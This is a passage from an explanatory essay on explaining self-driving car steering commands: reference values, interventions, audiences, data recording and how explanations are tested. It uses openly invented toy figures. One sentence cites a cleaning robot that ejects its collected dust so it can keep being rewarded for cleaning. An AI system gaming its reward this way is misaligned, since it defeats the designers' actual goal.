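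Objectives can be listed separately if the reward is a sum. Zhou and colleagues, for example, add terms for collisions, leaving the road, progress, smoothness and reaching the goal. The following values for the van are invented.

| | Move left round the van | Stay in the lane centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −0.2 | −3.0 | +2.8 |
| Progress | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Smoothness | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
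| Total | 4.4 | 1.9 | +2.5 |

This explanation shows that the manoeuvre makes the ride slightly less smooth in exchange for a much lower risk of hitting the van, a trade-off that an attribution map can't show.

The table compares manoeuvres because single commands would have almost equal values. If the toy policy outputs 0.010 instead of 0.012 for one frame and then continues as usual, the car is never more than about 6 mm from where it would have been. The gap is widest after about a second, and later commands gradually close it. An engineer who compared the values of the commands 0.012 and 0.010 for a single frame might conclude that the policy's choice between them was nearly arbitrary.

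The policy may also not use the predictions when it drives. In TD3, the algorithm that Dong and colleagues extend, one network predicts values during training and another learns to output the actions. Only the second is needed once the car is on the road. The values help to explain how training shaped the policy, but they aren't used to compute the command, and they may be wrong.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare outcomes by simulation instead. Their method, CEMA, works in three steps:

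1. Roll the scene back to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate many ways in which it could have continued (100 in their tests), some with the action and some without.
3. Compare the two groups.

To find the action's purpose, CEMA takes each part of the reward and subtracts its average without the action from its average with it. To find causes in the traffic, it fits a simple classifier that predicts from the other vehicles' behaviours whether the action occurs, and ranks those behaviours by their weights in the classifier. In one scenario, CEMA explains that a lane change will decrease the time to the goal because the vehicle in front will be slower. How far back CEMA rolls also depends on the question. It rolls back to just before the action when looking for a purpose, but to the start of the car's previous action when looking for causes in the traffic.

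In a study with 200 participants, people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people. The method suits the planner used in the study, which searches through possible manoeuvres and scores them by rewards of this kind. It would need changes for the van example, because CEMA describes driving by features such as accelerating, stopping or changing lanes, and moving 40 cm within a lane at constant speed changes none of them. Someone would have to add a feature for position in the lane and decide how large a movement counts. If the van stays parked in every simulation, its behaviour never varies, so the classifier can't give that behaviour any weight.

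### How people explain a car's behaviour

People readily explain driving by its purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to describe one car's behaviour, explain why it acted this way rather than another to reach its goal, explain what influenced it, and name changes that would have made it act differently. Even among the descriptions, 38% contained words of purpose, such as "to let".

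Explanations of goals and of influences scored about equally well, and both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones. Whatever the prompt, people found an explanation better and more trustworthy the more it seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions. This was the strongest predictor of both ratings. It made no difference whether the writers of the explanations believed a person or a computer was driving.

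The comparison was a little unfair to counterfactuals, because the writers were asked for changes to the scene but the raters judged their answers as explanations of the car's behaviour. The finding about human and automated drivers is also limited, because only the writers were given different descriptions of the driver. The rating questions always referred to a self-driving car.

More importantly, these explanations were of animations with no driving policy behind them, so there was no policy for the explanations to be faithful to. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it remains open whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a car will do. The study is good evidence about which explanations people find plausible, but it can't show that a car has the purposes those explanations mention.

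### Can a cloned policy have a purpose?

For a planner that maximises a reward, "in order to leave the van room" can refer to part of the calculation. The argument that it can't be true of a behaviour-cloned policy runs as follows:

1. Leaving room is the policy's own purpose only if the prospect of leaving room affects what the policy does.
2. That requires the policy to compare actions by their results, or its training to have rewarded it for leaving room.
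3. A policy like PilotNet outputs one number without comparing alternatives.
4. Behaviour cloning rewards only similarity to recorded actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as learning "without explicitly modeling the reward function".
5. Leaving room is therefore not the policy's purpose.

Premise 4 is true of the training objective. Premise 3 is true of the network's design, but whether it is true of what the network has learned is less certain. Estimating the clearance from obstacles would help a network predict human steering, so it might learn to do this without being explicitly trained to.

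Premise 2 is too strict. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues note that explanations by purpose are useful because a purpose can stay the same when circumstances change. A driver who intends to get home will take another route if the usual one is closed. By this weaker standard, a purpose can explain what a policy does if the policy keeps reaching the same result by different means. If a gust pushes the car 20 cm to the right, the toy policy raises its command by 0.0008 and brings the car back. It behaves as if it aimed to drive half a metre left of the lane centre. That aim differs from leaving room, because the policy would steer to the same position even if an oncoming lorry left space for only 30 cm.

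The argument therefore shows that cloning doesn't guarantee a purpose, but it doesn't rule out a cloned policy having one in this weaker sense. An engineer can test for one by changing the obstacle, the light and the car's starting position. The policy that responds to the van's shadow will fail when there is no shadow. If a policy leaves enough room for vans, skips and fallen trees, the purpose "to leave room" will predict its behaviour better than any list of visual triggers.

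A sentence about purpose may also be true of someone other than the policy.

| Whose purpose | Explanation | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's | "It moved left to leave the van room" | It still leaves room when the circumstances change |
| The demonstrators' | "The drivers it learned from moved left to leave vans room" | They had this aim, and training on their driving produced the response |
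| The designers' | "Its designers built it to pass parked vehicles safely" | They aimed for this when they chose the data, the training target and the tests |

The demonstrators' purposes can explain why a cloned policy tends to steer left of vans, but the policy's steering doesn't always serve those purposes. If some demonstrators leave room and others stay in the lane, a policy that averages their steering may do neither well.

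The designers' purpose may differ again. When NVIDIA's group trained PilotNet to predict the lane centre, they wanted it to stay in the middle of the lane, whatever human drivers did near parked vehicles. Designers can express their purpose more explicitly in a reward than in recordings, but a policy trained on that reward can still miss the purpose. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner whose designers wanted a clean floor but rewarded it for cleaning, so it ejects the dust it has collected in order to go on cleaning.

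After an accident, it matters whether an explanation gives the car's purpose or its designers' purpose. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues warn that a company could describe its car as if a person had been driving, to draw attention away from the designers. Saying "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could lead people to judge the car's intentions, when they should be asking what its designers trained it to do and how they tested it.

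## What a good explanation of a steering command contains, and for whom

A passenger, an engineer and a crash investigator may all ask why the car steered at 0.012 when it passed the van. They need answers of very different lengths, but the answers should agree. The project described in MIT CSAIL's *The Car Can Explain!* aims for explanations that a distracted user can understand, backed by rigorous detail for anyone who has to decide who or what was accountable.

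### Three existing lists

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at when US law requires people to explain their decisions. They concluded that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or the reverse?

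These questions suit a loan, which a bank either grants or refuses, but each needs something more for a steering command. The group would ideally order the main factors by significance, but whether the bend or the van comes first depends on the reference value. Almost any change to the image alters the command slightly, so the answer to whether changing a factor would change the command is nearly always "yes" unless somebody sets a tolerance.

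The question about similar cases is harder to answer in a closed loop, because each steering command moves the car and so affects the next command. One second into the manoeuvre, the toy policy that eases off as the car moves over outputs a smaller command, even though the van and the bend are the same.

Nauta and colleagues collected twelve properties of a good explanation from the research literature. The right-hand column applies them to the van.

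| Property | Meaning | For the command of 0.012 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | it is faithful to the model | did the van really raise the command? |
| Completeness | how much of the model's behaviour it covers | all of the 0.012, or only 0.002 of it? |
| Consistency | identical inputs get identical explanations | does the same image always get the same answer? |
| Continuity | similar inputs get similar explanations | does the answer survive to the next image? |
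| Contrastivity | it separates this outcome from others | why 0.012 rather than 0.010? |
| Covariate complexity | its terms are ones people understand | "van" instead of pixel values |
| Compactness | its size | a sentence or forty pages? |
| Composition | its format | curvature, centimetres, a map or words? |
| Confidence | it includes a measure of certainty | how far off might the 0.002 be? |
| Context | it fits the user's needs | who is asking? |
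| Coherence | it agrees with what people already believe | would a driver find it reasonable? |
| Controllability | the user can influence it | can the passenger choose another comparison? |

None of the twelve properties requires a unit or a time span. A correct explanation can even score badly on continuity. For example, if the reference is the previous command, the van's contribution drops from 0.002 to zero between two almost identical images.

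Zablocki and colleagues list who needs explanations of driving models, and why.

| Who | Why | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and citizens | trust, managing the situation | intrinsic, post-hoc or persuasive explanations | before or after |
| Designers and certification bodies | debugging, finding limitations, improving later versions | results broken down by situation, rare cases, intrinsic or post-hoc explanations | before or after |
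| Courts, regulators and insurers | liability, accountability | exhaustive and precise explanations, training and validation data | after |

This list is the most useful one for deciding how long an explanation should be, but it sets no minimum that all three groups should get. The word "persuasive" in the passenger's row is worrying, since a false sentence can persuade. "Before" is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Zablocki and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations increased trust more when they came before the car acted. But PilotNet computes one command at a time and has no planned path, so telling a passenger about the nudge in advance would require a policy that outputs one.

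### Seven things to include

Together, the lists and the van example suggest seven items:

1. the command, with its unit
2. the reference value and the tolerance
3. signed contributions in the same unit
4. evidence from intervention
5. the time span
6. the range of conditions over which the account holds
7. what remains unexplained

The explanation should include the command and its unit, because "it steered left" is true of both a curvature of 0.012 and one of 0.010. A curvature may mean nothing to most people, so the explanation for them should give the size as centimetres of sideways movement. If a planner and a controller produced the command together, the explanation should also give the planned path.

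An explanation of a steering command needs a reference value, so that readers know which difference it explains, and a tolerance, so that they know which differences are too small to matter. A fixed default reference, such as the policy's command on the same road without parked vehicles or other temporary objects, would stop the writer from picking whichever reference makes the policy look best. That default can hide faults in how the policy takes empty bends, so an engineer also needs to compare the command on the empty bend with the lane's curvature on a map.

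Contributions need signs because two large effects can cancel out. They should also be in the unit of the command, so that a reader can see whether they account for it. Against this, a division among features is partly a matter of convention when the features interact, as they do when a policy moves left only if there is both a van and some free space. The explanation can avoid choosing a convention by listing what happened when each thing was removed alone and when both were removed together. Suppose an engineer does this for the body of the van and its shadow, with these invented results:

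| Removed from the image | Command | Change |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0120 | – |
| shadow only | 0.0118 | −0.0002 |
| body only | 0.0103 | −0.0017 |
| both | 0.0100 | −0.0020 |

The separate changes add up to 0.0019. The remaining 0.0001 disappears only when both are gone, so the engineer can report it as a joint effect instead of assigning it to either.

These rows are also evidence from intervention, which an explanation needs because a cause that looks correct may have had no effect on the policy. However, no camera recorded the edited images, so the network may be reacting to the editing itself. As a control, the engineer can erase an equally large patch of empty verge and run the policy again. If that changes the command by 0.0001, then the body's effect of 0.0017 is clearly real, while the joint effect of 0.0001 could be a by-product of the editing.

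The time span matters because the van accounts for less than a millimetre of movement over one command but 40 cm over three seconds. The second figure depends on a simulator, so it is best to give both figures and state which comes from real recordings.

People generalise from an explanation even when it makes no general claim, so it should state the conditions in which it has been tested. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect an explanation to hold only in related situations. In their medical example, an explanation of how a frail, elderly patient was treated should also apply to a similar patient who is less frail, but not to a young person with cancer. Likewise, an explanation of the van's effect should hold for a van that sticks out 10 cm less, but needn't hold for a lorry at night. Nobody can list every condition that might matter, but a list of the tested conditions is still useful if it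 doesn't imply that the explanation holds in others.

The last item, what remains unexplained, should include only the part of the steering command that the contributions don't cover and any questions that someone asked and the tests didn't settle. It can easily turn into a disclaimer such as "Other factors may also have contributed", which helps nobody because it is true of every command.

### The same explanation in three lengths

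The following explanations use the realistic toy policy and the invented test results.

For the passenger, one sentence is enough: "The car moved about 40 cm to the left over three seconds because of the parked van; otherwise it would have stayed in the middle of the lane."

The engineer's record needs about a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Command | 0.0120 per metre, left positive, in the first image where the van has an effect; speed 15 m/s; policy version |
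| Reference and tolerance | 0.0100, from the same image without the van and its shadow; the map gives 0.0100 for the lane; tolerance 0.0005, or about 6 cm after one second |
| Contributions | body +0.0017, shadow +0.0002, joint effect +0.0001 |
| Interventions | the three edits above; erasing a patch of verge changed the command by 0.0001 |
| Time span | three seconds, 90 commands; 40 cm left of centre with the van, 0 cm in a simulation without it |
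| Range tested | daylight, dry road, 10 to 20 m/s, vehicles intruding by up to 0.8 m |
| Unexplained | which units in the network carry the van's effect; whether the policy responds to vans at night |

A crash raises questions whose answers aren't in this record. Suppose the lane is 3.2 m wide and the car, with its mirrors, is 2 m wide. A car in the lane centre would pass the van with a gap of 10 cm, and the extra 40 cm widens the gap to 50 cm. Half a second before the car draws level, the van's driver opens a door that reaches out 80 cm, and the car hits it.

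The investigator's file would contain everything in the engineer's record, and also:

- every image, speed reading and other input from before the van came into view until the collision, with the command that followed each
- the exact network weights and software, so that somebody else can repeat the tests
- the results relative to several references, which the investigator has chosen
- tests of anything the investigator asks about, such as the door
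- the training target, and the recordings of drivers passing parked vehicles
- a list of all the tests run, including those that didn't support the manufacturer's account

In this case, the investigator would probably care less about the command of 0.012 than about the last 15 commands. If erasing the door from those images leaves the commands the same, the policy did not respond to the door, and the investigator needs to find out why. An explanation that covers only what the policy responded to would leave out the door. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes a harder case, the "Molly problem" posed by the International Telecommunication Union. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Omeiza suggests that a faithful record of what the car observed, and of the road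 rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause.

| | Passenger | Engineer | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and direction of the difference | in centimetres | in curvature and centimetres | in both, for every command |
| What it is compared with | the middle of the lane | the empty bend and the map | several references |
| Tolerance | left out | one value | one value, and the results at others |
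| Cause | the van | body, shadow and joint effect | anything the investigator asks about |
| Evidence from intervention | left out of the sentence | results | results and the means to repeat them |
| Time span | three seconds | three seconds | from before the van came into view to the crash |
| Range tested | left out | listed | listed, with further tests in the conditions of the crash |
| What remains unexplained | left out | listed | listed |

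All three explanations keep the size and direction of the difference, the comparison, the cause and the time span. The passenger's sentence doesn't mention evidence, but the manufacturer still has to have it. A car can't erase vans and simulate three seconds of driving while the passenger waits, so the tests have to be done beforehand. The display should then show the sentence only in conditions those tests covered. Otherwise, leaving the range of conditions out of the sentence would be misleading, because a passenger who read it by day would expect the same at night.

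### Was the command right?

Courts and insurers often want a justification as well. Doshi-Velez and colleagues remark that when people talk about explaining a decision, they generally mean giving "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome". Someone writing the explanation may be tempted to add that 0.012 was a safe command.

A justification rests on different facts from an explanation, so where somebody needs one, it is better placed beside the explanation under its own heading. Whether 50 cm was enough room depends on the road, the traffic and a standard for how closely a car may pass a parked vehicle, but not on what raised the command. If the standard were one metre, the car's left side would have had to cross the centre line by 30 cm, which could have been the worse choice if another car was oncoming.

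We can also judge whether the car should have avoided the door without using the network's weights or any edited image. An extra 0.0107 of leftward curvature for the last half second would have moved the car 30 cm further left, just enough to miss the door. The total curvature would have been about 0.0205, which at 15 m/s means a sideways acceleration of 4.6 m/s², nearly half that of gravity. A car can probably manage that on a dry road if it reacts at once.

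A passenger may care only about safety and have no use for an explanation without a verdict, but a verdict from the manufacturer would be worth little without the standard used to reach it. The law sometimes requires no explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that under US product liability law, a person injured by a poor design can recover damages without anyone establishing how the design decision was made. An explanation of the steering could still help engineers prevent another crash, even if it didn't affect who paid damages.

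### What drivers and passengers do with a message

Experiments give some support for including a cause in the explanation given to a passenger. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Equal groups of students heard "Car is braking" (how), "Obstacle ahead" (why), both in one sentence, or nothing.

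Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and its cause. Drivers also accepted the system more when the message included the cause. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action makes drivers leave the driving to the car.

This was the only one of six driving measures with a significant effect, and with about 16 people in each group it could partly be luck. The results for feelings are hard to use because the scores contradict the conclusion. Koo and colleagues conclude that the combined message made drivers feel worst, but they give that group a score of 15.57 and the group they say felt best 11.75, on a scale where higher is supposed to mean more positive. The participants were also still steering, so a message could affect how safely they drove, unlike with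 a passenger.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) studied 39 passengers, who each took three simulated rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality headset. On one ride, the explanations were vague and called every car, van or bicycle a "vehicle". On the other two, they were specific but included deliberate mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The car drove properly on all three rides.

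| Average rating (1 to 7) | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

According to the paper's abstract, passengers felt safer with specific explanations when there were few errors, but the difference between 4.89 and 4.93 was not significant. There is clearer evidence that frequent mistakes in the explanations made passengers more anxious, even though the driving was no worse.

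Making specific explanations accurate is better than making them vague, since vague sentences brought no measurable gain in the study over specific ones that were nearly always right. A manufacturer could still prefer vagueness because it hides errors. "Moving left for a vehicle" stays true when the perception system mistakes a van for a bus, so the passenger never learns of the mistake. But a passenger who can't catch errors also can't notice when the car's perception is getting worse. The study didn't test sizes, so its results don't show whether passengers would welcome "40 cm" or find it distracting.

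Passengers may not want to hear every explanation. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) had 41 people ride in a simulated self-driving car while watching the road, using a phone now and then, or watching a video on the phone. In one condition the car spoke at every event. In the other it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing. People found the selective version more appropriate and much less of an interruption, but trusted the two about equally. The researchers had fixed in advance when the car would speak, so the result supports their particular choices of timing more than any general rule.

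A passenger who is watching the road has probably seen the van and may not need the explanation. The car could show it on a screen when somebody asks instead of reading it aloud, which would not make it less accurate.

All three experiments took place in simulators, where nobody could get hurt. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, note that most research on how people experience self-driving cars relies on surveys, simulators or staged automation, often with participants unusually keen on technology. Their field studies put 144 people in automated vehicles in real traffic and used signals such as heartbeat, breathing and voice to infer how they felt. Such measurements could show whether a message calms a passenger on a real road, but not whether the passenger has understood it.

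There is less evidence about the other two lengths. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims that most explanation methods are still designed for developers rather than passengers. But a method designed for engineers may never have been tested with them, and the experiments above don't show how engineers or investigators use a record or a file.

### What the car has to record

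An investigator can have the file only if the car has stored the data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people usually remember enough to explain a decision later, whereas an AI system keeps only what its designers chose to store. They recommend storing data from each decision so that someone can reconstruct and probe that decision afterwards.

The parties to a lawsuit often don't determine which factors matter until after the event, so saving a list of reasons at the time would not be enough. If someone later asks about a door, they can find the answer in the stored images but not in a log entry that reads "van, +0.002".

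A car that computes 30 steering commands a second produces 108,000 in an hour, and hardly any will need an explanation. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society demands an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and there is reason to suspect that it was. Their example of grounds for suspicion is a self-driving car that suddenly veers off an empty road. It therefore makes sense to store the inputs routinely and write an explanation only when somebody has grounds to ask for one.

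UN vehicle regulations already require some recording. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, requires a log of events such as the system switching on or off, requests for the driver to take over, and the start of emergency manoeuvres. UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which save measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, so newer cars may have to store more.

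An investigator could learn from the log and the recorder whether the system was driving and how the car moved, but these records would not be enough for the file. As first adopted, neither regulation requires the car to keep its camera images or the manufacturer to keep the network's weights, and without both, nobody can erase the van from the images and run the policy again. The steering record may also be too coarse. In a car whose steering wheel turns 15 times as far as its front wheels, the van's effect of 0.002 is about 5° at the steering wheel, so a recorder has to measure more finely than that to show it.

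Storage is not an obstacle for a network of PilotNet's size. Each input image has 66 by 200 pixels with three values per pixel, which takes about 40 kilobytes. Thirty seconds of images take up 36 megabytes, and the 250,000 weights take up about one megabyte. Current models with several cameras and far more weights need much more space, but the manufacturer can keep the weights centrally while the car stores only the version number.

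Privacy is a more awkward problem. Zablocki and colleagues mention that researchers have developed automatic anonymisation because raw recordings contain people and licence plates. But blurring the van's licence plate changes the pixels, which may change the steering command. An investigator who receives only blurred images should first check that the policy still outputs 0.012 for them.

### How to test the explanation

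Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three kinds. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, and application-grounded evaluation gives the intended users their real task.

Without any people, a program can check that the contributions and the joint effect add up to 0.002, and that the account holds throughout the range tested. Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group propose a check of this kind. They treat the explanation as a rule that makes its own predictions and ask whether these match the AI system's when the input changes slightly. For a steering command, the match needs a tolerance:

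|r(x′) − f(x′)| ≤ e for every tested input x′ near x

Here r is the rule, f is the policy, x is the actual input and e is the tolerance. If the rule gives 0.0112 for a van that intrudes by 30 cm and the policy outputs 0.0113, the rule passes at a tolerance of 0.0005. A program can count the failures, so the group suggest that regulators could require an explanation to hold only in a certain proportion of cases or in certain conditions.

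One of the tests that Nauta and colleagues collected suits steering well. Researchers create artificial data from a known rule, train a network on them and see whether the explanation method recovers the rule. For steering, they could render thousands of bends with parked vans and set each target command to the lane curvature plus 0.004 per metre of intrusion. An explanation method that gave 0.001 per metre would be wrong. Nauta and colleagues stress that the researchers must check that the network really learned the rule, for instance by reporting near-perfect accuracy. Accuracy isn't enough in this case, because if every van in the data has a shadow of matching size, a network that responds only to shadows will be just as accurate. Some of the images therefore need vans without shadows and shadows without vans.

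Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of explanation works. Researchers often skip that step. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only illustrative examples as evidence, and 22% included a study with people. About a quarter of those studies, or roughly 16 papers, used experts in the field.

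The passenger's sentence is easy to test on ordinary people. After reading that the car moved 40 cm for a van sticking out 50 cm, they could predict how far it will move for a van sticking out 25 cm (20 cm for the toy policy). They could also say how far the first van would have to move towards the kerb for the car to move only 10 cm (37.5 cm). Someone who had read only "moving left for the van" would have to guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest showing people two explanations and asking which is better. That test is easier to run, but it measures plausibility, and people might well prefer the sentence without the numbers.

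Testing the engineer's record requires real engineers and a real fault. Researchers could prepare several policies, some with a planted defect, give one group of engineers the record and another group a saliency map, and count how many in each group find the defect. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend including explanations written by people as a baseline, so a third group could receive notes from a colleague who has studied the policy. Whoever writes the record shouldn't know about the defects. If the planted defect is a response to shadows and the record already lists a test with the shadow removed, the engineers could find the defect just by reading the record.

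Researchers could test the investigator's file in a similar way by staging collisions in a simulator, where they know the cause because they built it in. They could give the same file to two teams working separately. If the teams disagreed about whether the policy had responded to the door, either the file would be missing something or the teams would have used different references and tolerances, and comparing their notes should show which.
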